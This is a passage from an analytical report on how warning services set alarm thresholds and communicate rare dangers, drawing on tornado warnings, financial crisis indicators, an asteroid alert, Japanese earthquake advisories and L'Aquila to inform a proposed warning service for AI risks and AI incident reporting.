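Brooks and Correia used the two bell curves to analyze hits and false alarms together, and reached a different conclusion. In the early 1990s the curves moved apart as skill improved, most likely because of a new radar network. In the late 1990s skill stayed the same, but forecasters began to warn on weaker evidence. Skill improved again in the early 2000s. Then in 2012 the hit rate and the false-alarm ratio fell together, as they do when forecasters start to require stronger evidence but their skill stays the same.

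The timing suggests that forecasters were responding to calls for fewer false alarms, made in reviews after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. Brooks and Correia also checked other explanations. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes had barely changed and could account for less than a tenth of the fall in the hit rate. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had not come under the same pressure, showed little or no change in 2012. The weather service had also cut the usual length of a tornado warning from 45 minutes to 30, which lowered the hit rate a little further.

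The exact size of the shift is less certain. Nobody records how many harmless storms forecasters considered and correctly chose not to warn about, so Brooks and Correia had to assume a number. They argue that another plausible number would change the figures but not the pattern, and the thunderstorm comparison supports their argument.

Reducing false alarms also substantially lowered the hit rate. At that point on the curve, lowering the false-alarm ratio by one percentage point lowers the hit rate by about two. Most of the newly missed tornadoes were weak, so the tradeoff may have been worthwhile, but it wasn't based on a calculation. Brooks and Correia know of no work that estimates the costs of the two kinds of error. The threshold also varies across the country. Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, point to numerous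 studies in which forecasters differed greatly in their thresholds and in the outside factors that influenced them.

A warning service's score also depends heavily on how a hit is defined. Until October 2007, the weather service counted a tornado warning as a hit even if it went out after the tornado had formed. Brooks and Correia point out that a service could have scored 100 per cent by reporting only tornadoes already on the ground. Under the same rule, an AI service could score 100 per cent by reporting every attack after it began.

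The official average lead time had a similar flaw. It counted a tornado without an advance warning as having a lead time of zero, so the average could rise without warnings coming any earlier. The average did rise for years, entirely because forecasters warned of more tornadoes. Notice for tornadoes with an advance warning stayed at about 19 minutes from 1986 to 2011.

### Financial crises and the signals method

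Economists have tried to set warning thresholds for currency crises, which are much rarer than tornadoes. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed watching a set of economic indicators and treating an unusual value as a signal that one may follow within 24 months. Kaminsky and Reinhart later extended the method to banking crises.

*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) describes a way to set the threshold for a warning. A crisis is a month in which a country's exchange rate and foreign reserves fall far more than usual. For each of 15 indicators, such as exports or the growth of domestic credit, the analyst tests thresholds on past data. With a threshold of 80 for credit growth, the indicator signals whenever growth is in the highest 20 per cent of that country's values. The analyst keeps the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal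 ratio, which is the false-positive rate divided by the hit rate.

In Berg and Pattillo's data up to April 1995, the best indicator was an overvalued currency. Its ratio was 0.25, meaning it signalled four times as often in the two years before a crisis as at other times. Several indicators had ratios above 1, so they signalled less often before a crisis than at other times. A combined index gave the better indicators more weight and turned the result into a probability of crisis.

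Choosing the lowest ratio ignores C and L. An indicator that signals once in 30 years and happens to be right has a perfect ratio, even if it misses every other crisis.

A harder test of thresholds fitted to old crises is to apply them to new ones. Berg and Pattillo applied their fitted thresholds to May 1995 to December 1997, which includes the Asian financial crisis. They had 460 monthly observations from various countries, 122 of them from the two years before a crisis. When an alarm required a probability of 50 per cent, the method raised only six alarms. Five were correct, giving a hit rate of 4 per cent. Lowering the required probability to 25 per cent raised the hit rate to 25 per cent and the false-alarm ratio to 63 per cent.

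At the lower threshold, a crisis followed 37 per cent of months with an alarm and 24 per cent of months without one. This was better than guessing, and Berg and Pattillo found the difference statistically significant. Their test probably overstates the evidence for the method, because neighbouring months in one country are far from independent. Two rival models they tested did worse and gave no useful forecasts.

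From 1999 onwards, the International Monetary Fund tracked several such models as events unfolded. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one long-horizon model beat guesswork, credit-rating agencies and private analysts. The evidence on a second model was unclear, and two short-horizon private-sector models generally did poorly.

Banking regulators have had more success with a simpler indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap. This is a country's total private debt, as a percentage of national income, minus the long-term trend of that percentage. A country with debt of 150 per cent and a trend of 138 has a gap of 12 points. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements, sets the warning threshold at 9 points, which has the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among thresholds that would have caught at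 least two-thirds of past crises.

British data show how sensitive the results can be to the choice of threshold. The gap exceeded 9 points before both of Britain's recent banking crises, in 1991 and 2007. A threshold above 11.5 would have missed the 2007 crisis, halving the hit rate, while one below 9 would only have added false alarms. Two crises are far too few to set a threshold for one country, so the bank pools data from 42 jurisdictions that had 30 crises between them.

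*Early warning indicators of banking crises* also warns against the common mistake of reading the share of crises preceded by a signal as the chance that a signal will be followed by a crisis. In the bank's sample, a signal that preceded 66 per cent of crises meant around a 50 per cent chance of one. Requiring a boom in house prices as well as in debt lowered the noise-to-signal ratio to between about 12 and 21 per cent, depending on the measure of debt, even though the two are far from independent because they rise together in a boom.

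Beutel (2018) found that conventional statistical models could have predicted the 2007–08 crisis in many countries using only earlier data, and that machine learning added little. This is encouraging, although hindsight may make it easier to pick the right variables. In June 2017, the credit gap and a measure of debt payments were both at red-alert levels in Canada, China and Hong Kong. None of the three had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years, so these were false alarms by the bank's own definition. However, Chinese property developers began to default in 2021, and the credit gap often signals five to seven years early, so it may have detected a real weakness in China.

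Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found the gap less reliable in emerging economies, where they had at most ten crises to learn from. They also point out that once banks or governments react to an indicator, fewer crises may follow its signals, which makes a useful indicator look less accurate. An AI warning service would have the same problem, because if a developer fixed a fault after each warning, the warnings would look like false alarms in the record.

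### When the loss is a catastrophe

The cost-loss rule works for sheep but gives strange results when L is enormous. For the service with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 per day, suppose suspending a model costs $50 million a day and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $5 trillion. C/L is then 1 in 100,000. After an alarm, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 112, far above that threshold, so the developer should suspend the model. But because the service misses one event in ten, the probability on a day without an alarm is about 1 in 99,000. This is also above the threshold, so under the rule the developer should never run the model.

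The forecasts have no value in this situation because the right decision is the same every day. For example, a reader of Finley's forecasts with a C/L of 0.5 per cent should shelter whatever Finley predicts.

If the base rate were 1 in 10 million per day instead, an alarm would raise the probability to only about 1 in 111,000, and the developer should keep the model running despite it. Nobody has a usable base rate for the worst AI events, so analysts applying the same rule to the same monitoring data could defend either shutting the model down permanently or ignoring every alarm.

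A permanent warning would also fall short of its calculated benefit. Roulston and Smith assume that people comply less as false alarms become more common, and in their model compliance falls to zero when the warning is always on. A precaution worth taking every day is better required by a safety standard, as fire doors are.

**Graded actions.** The rule allows only full protection or no action. A service could instead set a separate threshold for each of several steps by comparing the step's extra cost with the extra loss it prevents. This example divides the same $50 million and $5 trillion among three steps, using invented shares.

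| Step | Extra cost per day | Extra loss prevented | Take this step above a daily probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring, specialists on call | $0.1 million | $0.5 trillion | 1 in 5 million |
| Block the riskiest functions | $4.9 million | $2 trillion | About 1 in 410,000 |
| Suspend the model | $45 million | $2.5 trillion | About 1 in 56,000 |

On an ordinary day, when the probability of the event is 1 in 99,000, the developer should keep monitoring and block the riskiest functions. Suspension is justified only after an alarm, so the forecasts again affect what the developer should do.

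Bank regulation already works in steps. Under the international Basel rules, regulators can require banks to hold extra capital when debt is growing too fast. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis explain that the guide for setting this extra capital starts at a credit gap of 2 points and reaches its maximum, 2.5 per cent, at 10 points. They cite estimates that one percentage point of extra capital lowers national income by a modest 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, calculate that if European regulators had followed the guide before 2007, the extra capital would have covered the €240 billion that governments spent on stabilising banks.

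They also found that European regulators do not follow the guide today. Many now require banks to hold a little extra capital even in normal times, in effect accepting that their signals may come too late. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) describes this approach as increasingly common.

Steps reduce the problem but do not remove it. If the catastrophe in the table were ten times as costly, the threshold for suspension would drop to about 1 in 560,000, and the model would again be off every day. The developer would also have to know how much of the loss each step prevents, which can only be guessed for an event that has never happened.

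A service could decide how many false alarms people will put up with, say one a year, and set the threshold to match. Roulston and Smith's model gives some support for this. Its simplest version assumes that low and high probabilities are equally common and that the compliance rate equals the threshold. The best threshold is then 58 per cent, even when protection costs almost nothing. They note that this is close to the 60 per cent Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather.

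But the benefit is very small for rare events. Roulston and Smith find that raising the threshold above C/L saves less than 5 per cent when confident forecasts are very uncommon and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Under those conditions, people respond only to near-certain warnings, which can hardly ever be issued.

A limit on alarms also means more missed events. On the bell-curve model, cutting the imaginary service's false alarms from three or four a year to one would lower its hit rate from 90 to about 80 per cent, and allowing only one per decade would lower it to about 56 per cent. Whether that is worth it depends on L, so people would still have to discuss L, which the limit was supposed to let them avoid. The limit should at least be an average, because a service with a strict yearly quota might use it up by March and be unable to issue warnings for the rest of the year.

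Elected representatives could decide how much risk, and how many false alarms, the public should accept, much as governments do for other dangers. One precedent is a 1993 US law on government performance, which provides the framework for judging tornado warnings. *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Schoor, Gibbs and Camp, 2018) lists the framework's three measures as the hit rate, false alarms and lead time. Astronomers also have an agreed probability at which they notify governments of a possible asteroid impact.

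The advantage of an official tolerance is that someone answerable to voters chose it, rather than whoever is on shift or the developer who would have to pay for the suspension. But it can be crude. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, object that the US targets are the same for a tornado that damages a barn and one that destroys a town. An AI service would need separate tolerances for a stolen password and an engineered pathogen.

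Voters and ministers don't know the base rate of catastrophes either, so if they set a tolerance of one in a million years, nobody could tell whether a developer had met it. The only recorded mistakes would be false alarms, so all the complaints would be about them.

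## How should a rare danger be announced, and what do false alarms cost?

How much people complain about a false alarm depends partly on what the service told them beforehand. Most warnings of a rare danger are not followed by the event, even when the forecasters have the odds right. In early 2025 astronomers prepared their audience for that, and most of the press coverage stayed calm. Japan's government had more difficulty with an earthquake advisory in 2024. In 2009 an Italian official told the people of L'Aquila that there was no danger, and within a week an earthquake had killed 309 people.

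### An asteroid at 3 per cent

A telescope in Chile found asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and early calculations gave it about a 0.05 per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that the estimate reached 0.55 per cent on 21 January, passed 1 per cent on 27 January, peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and was below 1 per cent two days later. By 24 February it had dropped to 0.004 per cent, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which passes such news to the United Nations, closed the case with its *Final Notification* (2025).

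The asteroid stayed on the same path throughout. Only the astronomers' knowledge of the path changed. No telescope measures a position exactly, so many slightly different orbits fit the same observations. If astronomers run all of those orbits forward to December 2032, the asteroid could be anywhere along a long, thin strip of space. The chance of an impact is roughly the share of the strip that the Earth covers. Here is a simplified version, with an Earth 12,800 kilometres across and an asteroid equally likely to be anywhere on the strip:

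| Length of the strip | Is the Earth on it? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 km | Yes | 1% |
| 427,000 km | Yes | 3% |
| 200,000 km | No | 0 |

Each new observation shortens the strip. As long as the Earth is still on it, the Earth covers a growing share and the probability rises. Once the end of the strip moves past the Earth, the probability collapses. Had the asteroid really been heading for the Earth, the strip would have gone on shrinking around the planet until the chance reached 100 per cent. (In the real calculation the middle of the strip is likelier than its ends, so the fall is steep but not instant.)

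A rise like this is no reason to expect another. A well-calculated probability already allows for everything the next observation might show, so it equals the average of the values it may take next. From 1.3 per cent, the chance of ever reaching 10 per cent is at most 13 per cent, because anything higher would push the average above 1.3 per cent. The same check works on any forecaster, including an AI warning service. If the service's 1 per cent forecasts climbed to 10 per cent one time in three, those forecasts should have started higher.

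IAWN sent its first notice on 29 January, when the chance of impact was 1.3 per cent. The network's threshold is 1 per cent for any object larger than about 10 metres, and it had not previously used it outside an exercise. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) opens with a table of the probability, the date, the regions at risk, the likely size, the expected damage and the period in which new information would arrive. Below the table, the network put the chance of a safe pass at almost 99 per cent. It also forecast that by the time the asteroid faded from view in April, the probability could rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop back below the threshold.

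The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) likewise reminded the public in January that an asteroid's impact probability often rises before it quickly drops to zero, and linked to a video explaining why. Richard Binzel, who devised the Torino scale that rates asteroid threats from 0 to 10, told Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* that the scale's description of level 3 already included such a drop. On 4 February IAWN (2025) also decided that it would next write to governments only if the chance of impact rose above 10 per cent or fell below 1 per cent, which spared them a formal notice for each change in between.

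Borzych judges the public communication "generally a public relations success". He bases this on press articles, emails and interviews with 36 specialists, many of whom had done the work. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public. Reporters kept asking why the number changed. One newspaper redrew an amateur's map of the possible impact zone so that it crossed extra countries, and smaller papers copied it. The public could only wait, so the episode can't show whether people would have followed an instruction.

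The system was less good at reaching specialists. Radar could have determined the orbit early, but the last day for radar observations was probably 29 December, before NASA had confirmed that the asteroid belonged even at level 1. Astronomers at an infrared telescope in Hawaii had until 2 January but didn't know they were needed. Asteroids reach level 1 only two or three times a year, so alerting these specialists automatically would be little trouble. IAWN tried this in April 2025 with another asteroid, which fell back to level 0 within days. Because false alarms cause so little trouble, specialists can be alerted at a lower threshold than governments.

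Astronomers were also lucky. If the asteroid had faded from view while its estimated chance of impact was 3 per cent, that estimate would have stood until the asteroid returned in 2028. An AI service would often be left with a similarly unresolved estimate, because more testing of a model doesn't reliably push the odds of a catastrophe towards zero or certainty. The service therefore shouldn't promise that its next update will settle the matter.

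### Japan's week of caution

On the afternoon of 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Kyushu, at the western end of the Nankai Trough. A giant earthquake along the trough could kill hundreds of thousands of people. A panel of seismologists met within the hour, and at 7:15 that evening the Japan Meteorological Agency issued the first advisory of its kind.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (気象庁) wrote in the headline of *南海トラフ地震臨時情報（巨大地震注意）* (2024) that a large earthquake was "relatively" more likely than in normal times. Further down, it reported that six of the 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide between 1904 and 2014 had been followed within a week by one of about magnitude 8 or more in the same area. The agency described this rate, 1 in 240, as about once in several hundred times.

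A reader needed the normal figure to judge how much higher this was. According to the Associated Press' *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion. What does it mean?*, the agency put the chance of a magnitude 8 or 9 earthquake in the trough at 70 to 80 per cent over 30 years. Spread evenly over 1,565 weeks, that is roughly 1 in 1,000 per week, so the risk had risen about fourfold. But this estimate relies on only six cases, so the true frequency could plausibly be anything from 1 in 110 to 1 in 650. Those six also happened all over the world, not in the Nankai Trough.

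The government asked people to go on with their lives, check their emergency supplies and be ready to flee. That seems about right for a danger of 1 in 240, since checking supplies takes minutes and evacuating a coast for a week would be ruinous. But the advisory came just before the mid-August holidays. The resort town of Shirahama closed its beaches for the week, and the railway company JR Central slowed its bullet trains on part of the Tokyo-Osaka line.

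*令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題* (Yasumoto 安本, 2026) reports two online surveys of about 9,400 people each, one that same weekend and one in November. In the first, 81 per cent had heard of the advisory. Among those who had heard of it and lived in the designated risk area, 21 per cent checked their stocks of food and water, and 9 per cent checked that their furniture couldn't fall on them.

In the November survey, nearly half of respondents thought the government's request might help raise awareness, but about three in ten felt uneasy about whether they should carry on as normal, and a quarter didn't know exactly what to do. Most of the action came from people who were already prepared. In the risk area, 68 per cent of those who had secured most of their furniture beforehand checked it again, while 3.5 per cent of those who had secured none did something about it. The advisory seems to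 have widened the gap between the two groups.

The advisory affected holiday plans more. Of the 598 people with a trip planned for that week, 36 per cent changed or cancelled it. The share was almost as high for trips to prefectures outside the risk area (32 per cent) as for trips to those inside it (38 per cent), so some of the disruption fell on places the advisory didn't cover. Still, the people who changed or cancelled their trips were only about 3 per cent of everyone who had heard the advisory.

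The special request ended after a week, with a reminder that the danger remained. In a survey by the Cabinet Office (内閣府), *南海トラフ地震臨時情報を受けての防災対応に関するアンケート結果* (2024), only about two in ten municipalities had known the system well beforehand. Five municipalities issued evacuation notices and 30 opened shelters, while more than 500 did neither. In its review that December, *南海トラフ地震臨時情報(巨大地震注意)発表を受けての防災対応に関する検証と改善方策* (2024), the office promised a prompt joint press conference with the meteorologists next time, and diagrams showing how the advice differs from what people should do anyway.

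Japan runs a similar system for its northern Pacific coast, where a magnitude 7 earthquake preceded the great one of 2011 by two days. The agency first used it in December 2025 and used it again on 20 April 2026. Salina Post's *Japan warns of increased risk of mega-quake after a 7.7-magnitude one* reported that, for the second advisory, officials gave both the current chance of a giant earthquake, 1 per cent, and the normal chance, 0.1 per cent. Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026) reported that this advisory, which covered 182 municipalities, ended after a week. No giant earthquake occurred during either week-long advisory.

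Preparation was slightly better in the north. Yasumoto reports that 28 per cent of the people in the affected area who had heard of the December advisory checked their supplies after it, compared with 21 per cent in 2024. Hardly anyone changed travel plans, but it wasn't the holiday season, and the survey took place within two days of the advisory.

Rikuzentakata, which the 2011 tsunami devastated, surveyed its residents after both northern advisories. 菅野 (2026), in *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*, reports that 58 per cent had known about the system before the second advisory, up from 39 per cent before the first. Nine in ten wanted to keep it, although 31 per cent had done nothing in response. The head of the city's disaster office expected people to get used to the advisories, and was watching whether they would get into the habit of checking their supplies or of assuming that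 nothing will happen.

Many people seem willing to accept frequent false alarms of this mild kind. In *南海トラフ地震臨時情報に係るアンケート結果概要について* (2024), a survey by Tokushima prefecture (徳島県) in the Nankai risk area, 72 per cent of respondents wanted a notice if the chance of an earthquake rose even a little, and 20 per cent wanted none while the chance was low. The respondents chose to answer a survey about earthquakes, so the wider population may be less willing to receive such notices.

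### Reassurance in L'Aquila

In March 2009, after months of small earthquakes in the Italian city of L'Aquila, a laboratory technician alarmed residents with predictions based on radon gas. To calm them, the head of Italy's civil protection department sent a commission of leading scientists to the city, where they met on 31 March. According to the minutes, the scientists thought a large earthquake unlikely but did not rule one out.

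Most residents instead heard reassurance from the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis. Before the meeting, he told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger, because the small shocks were steadily releasing energy, and he agreed with the reporter that people might as well have a glass of wine. His explanation was wrong, because small shocks release only a tiny part of the energy of a large one, and a swarm of them makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely, though still improbable.

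Families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong shock. Two more shocks came on the evening of 5 April, and some families stayed in bed when they would once have gone outside. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 the next morning.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge was that they had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured people, 29 of whom the judge believed had died because they stayed indoors. Much of the world's press wrongly reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015.

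The Italian government had meanwhile asked an international commission what forecasters can and should do. Jordan, Chen, Gasparini and colleagues (2011), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, concluded that nobody can reliably predict the time and place of a large earthquake. Forecasters can say when the probability is higher than usual, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more, but it usually remains very low in absolute terms. The commission's advice included the following:

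- Publish forecasts regularly, in quiet periods as well as in a crisis, so that people learn what a normal figure looks like.
- Let scientists estimate the probability, and let civil authorities decide what to do about it.
- Fix the thresholds for each level of alert in advance, after weighing costs and benefits.
- Test forecasting methods on future earthquakes as well as past ones.

None of this would necessarily have led to an evacuation of L'Aquila. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) did a cost-benefit calculation and found that a general evacuation would not have been justified. They suggested concentrating on the weakest buildings and the softest ground. The officials could have told people that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that people in old stone houses who normally slept outside after a shock should keep doing so.

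An AI service would come under the same pressure whenever a frightening rumour about a model spread. If it had seen no sign of an attack so far, it should say only that, and not that there is no danger, although the two statements sound alike on the evening news.

### Which words people understand

Warning services favour expressions such as "unlikely" or "a serious possibility" because they seem easier than numbers. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, found that such expressions can convey little. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had discussed and agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

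The public also misreads words for probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the reports of the UN's climate panel, in which "very likely" officially means a chance of more than 90 per cent. Readers' estimates were much closer to 50 per cent, even when they could look up the official meanings. Putting the numbers beside the words brought the estimates closer to what the panel meant. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same in 24 countries.

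Announcing how much a risk has risen without saying where it started can do harm. In 1995 British drug regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. As Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) recount, the risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the next year England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 extra abortions. The headline of the Nankai advisory had the same weakness, since "relatively higher" could describe a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 240 or a rise to 1 in 2. A better headline would have given both weekly figures.

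In a laboratory experiment, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) sold insurance against unlikely losses and found that many people offered nothing while others offered far more than the expected loss. A warning about a rare danger may therefore produce the right average response even though many people ignore it and others panic. A clear instruction helps both groups because they don't have to work out for themselves how to respond to a 1 in 240 chance.

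**Describing the damage.** After the tornadoes of 2011, the US National Weather Service began adding descriptions of expected damage to its warnings. Casteel (2016) asked volunteers to imagine running a factory during a tornado warning, and they were more willing to send workers to shelter when the warning included these descriptions. Potter and colleagues (2018) showed more than 1,300 New Zealanders a warning of strong winds. Those who read about likely damage understood the threat better and worried more, but they were hardly more likely to say they would protect themselves. The results may differ because people can respond to a tornado with one obvious action, taking shelter, while preparing for strong winds involves several tedious tasks. Both studies used imaginary storms, so they don't show what people do in real ones.

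**Saying what to do.** People who receive a warning usually check it with somebody before they act. Wood and colleagues (2018) compared mobile phone alerts of different lengths and found that long ones, which described the threat and gave full instructions, made people less inclined to look for more information before acting. American phone alerts were limited to 90 characters at the time, and the limit is now 360. An AI service writing to a hospital has no such limit, but the first two lines should make sense alone because a night manager may read only those.

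### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

On 16 October 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency sent an urgent earthquake warning to the country from Hokkaido to central Japan after its system estimated the magnitude of an earthquake near the Kuril Islands at 9.9, which was far too high. The agency explained the warning the same day in *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026). The advisory of August 2024 contained no such error, but the earthquake it warned of did not follow. Both count towards the false-alarm ratio, although the agency can fix the system error behind the first, while for the second it can only explain that the event was unlikely to begin with.

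In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) estimated the harm from false alarms by comparing tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as tornado strength and time of day. Where the share of recent local warnings that proved false was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. They estimated that longer lead times prevented about as many casualties as the additional false alarms caused, so trading one for the other would not have reduced casualties overall.

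This evidence is strong in one way, because it concerns deaths, which a warning service is meant to prevent. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored warnings. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. For example, hills and trees may hide storms from both forecasters and residents.

Surveys should fill the gap, but their results conflict. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) compared how residents said they had responded to tornado warnings with the actual false-alarm ratio in their county. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to say they had taken shelter. But residents' estimates of the ratio were not clearly related to the actual figure, and they defined "false alarm" quite differently. Some would not call a warning false if a tornado passed through the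 next town.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. They too found no link between what people believed about false alarms and the real false-alarm ratio. Neither the real ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more care.

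The findings of Ripberger and colleagues (2015) fall between these. In their regional survey, people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and people who trusted it less were less ready to respond. Unlike the other two teams, they found that opinions about accuracy partly reflected the local record.

Much of the disagreement comes from the teams measuring different things: deaths, remembered behaviour and stated intentions. People tend to describe both their past behaviour and their intentions too favourably. Lim and colleagues also studied a single region, where the false-alarm ratio may vary too little between counties to show an effect. Trainor and colleagues found that false alarms changed people's behaviour but not their opinion of the warnings, which is odd unless the effect comes through neighbours, employers or local television. Taken together,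 the studies suggest that tornado false alarms lead to some deaths, but not that the public soon stops listening to warnings altogether.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment, which avoids the problem of comparing different places. Volunteers decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program. Salting cost money, but leaving an icy road unsalted cost much more. When the advice included many false alarms, the volunteers followed it less and made worse decisions. Reducing the false alarms slightly made no significant difference. Showing the probability of frost next to the advice improved both their compliance and their decisions.

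So probabilities seem to preserve trust, at least in a laboratory. A volunteer who salts the road because of a 30 per cent chance of freezing can see that the advice was reasonable even if the morning is mild, while one who was told only to salt the road is likely to think the advice was wrong. But the volunteers saw one result after another within an hour. A hospital that receives an AI warning once a year will learn little about the odds from experience, so the service would have to publish its record and explain it.

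How often alarms come probably matters more than how many are false. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of computer alerts about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts. The doctors were well trained and patients' lives were at stake, but they saw such alerts all day. By contrast, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina residents who had been through a needless hurricane evacuation in the summer of 1996. When another hurricane threatened that September, the earlier false alarm made little difference to whether they left. An AI service might send hospitals only a few warnings a year, which would put the hospitals in a position like the residents'. The service's own analysts go through hundreds of automatic flags a night, so their position is more like the doctors'.

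### What a complete warning contains

Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed decades of disaster research and concluded that a warning needs to say who is sending it, what the danger is, who is affected, when to act and what to do. The asteroid and earthquake cases suggest adding the probability and the time of the next message. An invented warning to hospitals could go like this:

| Part | Example |
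|---|---|
| Sender | The national AI warning centre, with the number of its duty desk |
| Danger and damage | Criminals are using AI agents to break into a booking system and lock patient records |
| Who is affected | Hospitals running version 4 of that system. Other hospitals need not do anything |
| When | Act before 8 pm today. This warning ends at 6 pm on Thursday |
| What to do | Disconnect the booking system from the internet and use paper forms. Do not cancel operations |
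| How likely | About 1 in 50 for each affected hospital this week, compared with 1 in 500 in a normal week |
| Next message | At 9 am tomorrow, or sooner if the chance passes 1 in 10 or the maker issues a repair |

The sentence about other hospitals is there because of the Japanese travellers who cancelled trips to places outside the risk area. The end time is there so that people don't have to guess when they can relax. The service also needs to write a cancellation message in advance. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistakenly sent every phone in the state a warning of an incoming missile. The state agency took 38 minutes to correct the mistake, partly because it had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert.

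Most of this research is about the general public, particularly Americans facing tornadoes. A warning service for AI risks would write mainly to officials, developers and the operators of hospitals and power grids. They have procedures, lawyers and colleagues to consult, and someone may later ask them why they did nothing. That could make them respond more reliably than households, but it could also slow them down or lead them to put protecting their employer ahead of protecting the public.

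Some of these findings probably apply to officials and companies too. Kent's colleagues, who were intelligence analysts, read the same words differently, so numbers should help officials as well. The findings on doctors show that training doesn't protect people from the effects of too many alerts. Many of Japan's municipalities didn't know what to do even though they had a legal duty to prepare, so officials need instructions as much as residents do. The experiments by Casteel and by LeClerc and Joslyn put volunteers in the role of a factory manager or a road authority, which is closer to a company's decision than to a family's, but the volunteers didn't face the losses a real company would.

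The estimate of deaths from false alarms is the hardest to apply to AI warnings. It reflects millions of people deciding within minutes whether to take shelter, while an AI warning might go to a few hundred companies and agencies. With so few recipients, the service could phone all of them afterwards and ask what they understood, what they did and what it cost them.

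## What can a warning service find out about a privately owned AI system?

Most of the evidence about a frontier model is on its developer's servers. Outsiders can read press reports and test the models on sale, governments can require developers to report certain incidents, and a few testers get access to a company's systems before the public does. A warning service would want all of these sources, because each lacks information that another might provide.

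### Press reports and public tests

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects public accounts of harm linked to AI. Anyone can submit an account, and editors group accounts of the same event under one incident number. By spring 2026, these numbers had passed 1,370. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort online news of AI incidents.

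In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compare incident reporting in nine American industries to find lessons for AI. They consider the independent databases a good first step, but find that the entries often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society rather than the companies that know what happened. A reporter can find out that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself, but not know which version of the model he used or which safeguards were on.

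Adding up press reports also gives a count, which is not a rate. Roughly,

reports = uses × harm per use × share noticed × share published.

News reports of harm from a product can double without the product becoming more dangerous. Suppose people use a product 100 million times in a year and one use in a million does harm. Somebody notices half of those 100 cases, and journalists write about a fifth of those, which makes 10 reports. The next year, a lawsuit gets editors interested and they cover two-fifths, which makes 20 reports. Reports would also have doubled if coverage had stayed at a fifth and use had doubled.

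A longer version of the same paper, Wei and Heim (2025), cites a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were recorded in the US regulator's reporting systems. The equivalent share for AI incidents is unknown.

A service could try to estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two databases. If one lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 24 are on both lists, then the second database contains 40 per cent of the first one's incidents. If it contains the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. But this method works only when the two lists are independent. Two databases that both depend on newspapers miss the same incidents, so the estimate would be too low, perhaps far too low.

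Software can at least speed up sorting incidents. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), AI models did nearly as well as people at assigning incidents to detailed categories of risk, but much worse with the EU's legal risk levels. After researchers refined the instructions, one model agreed with people at least as well as people agree with each other on all five classification schemes. The sample was small, though, and instructions tuned on one set of cases often work less well on the next.

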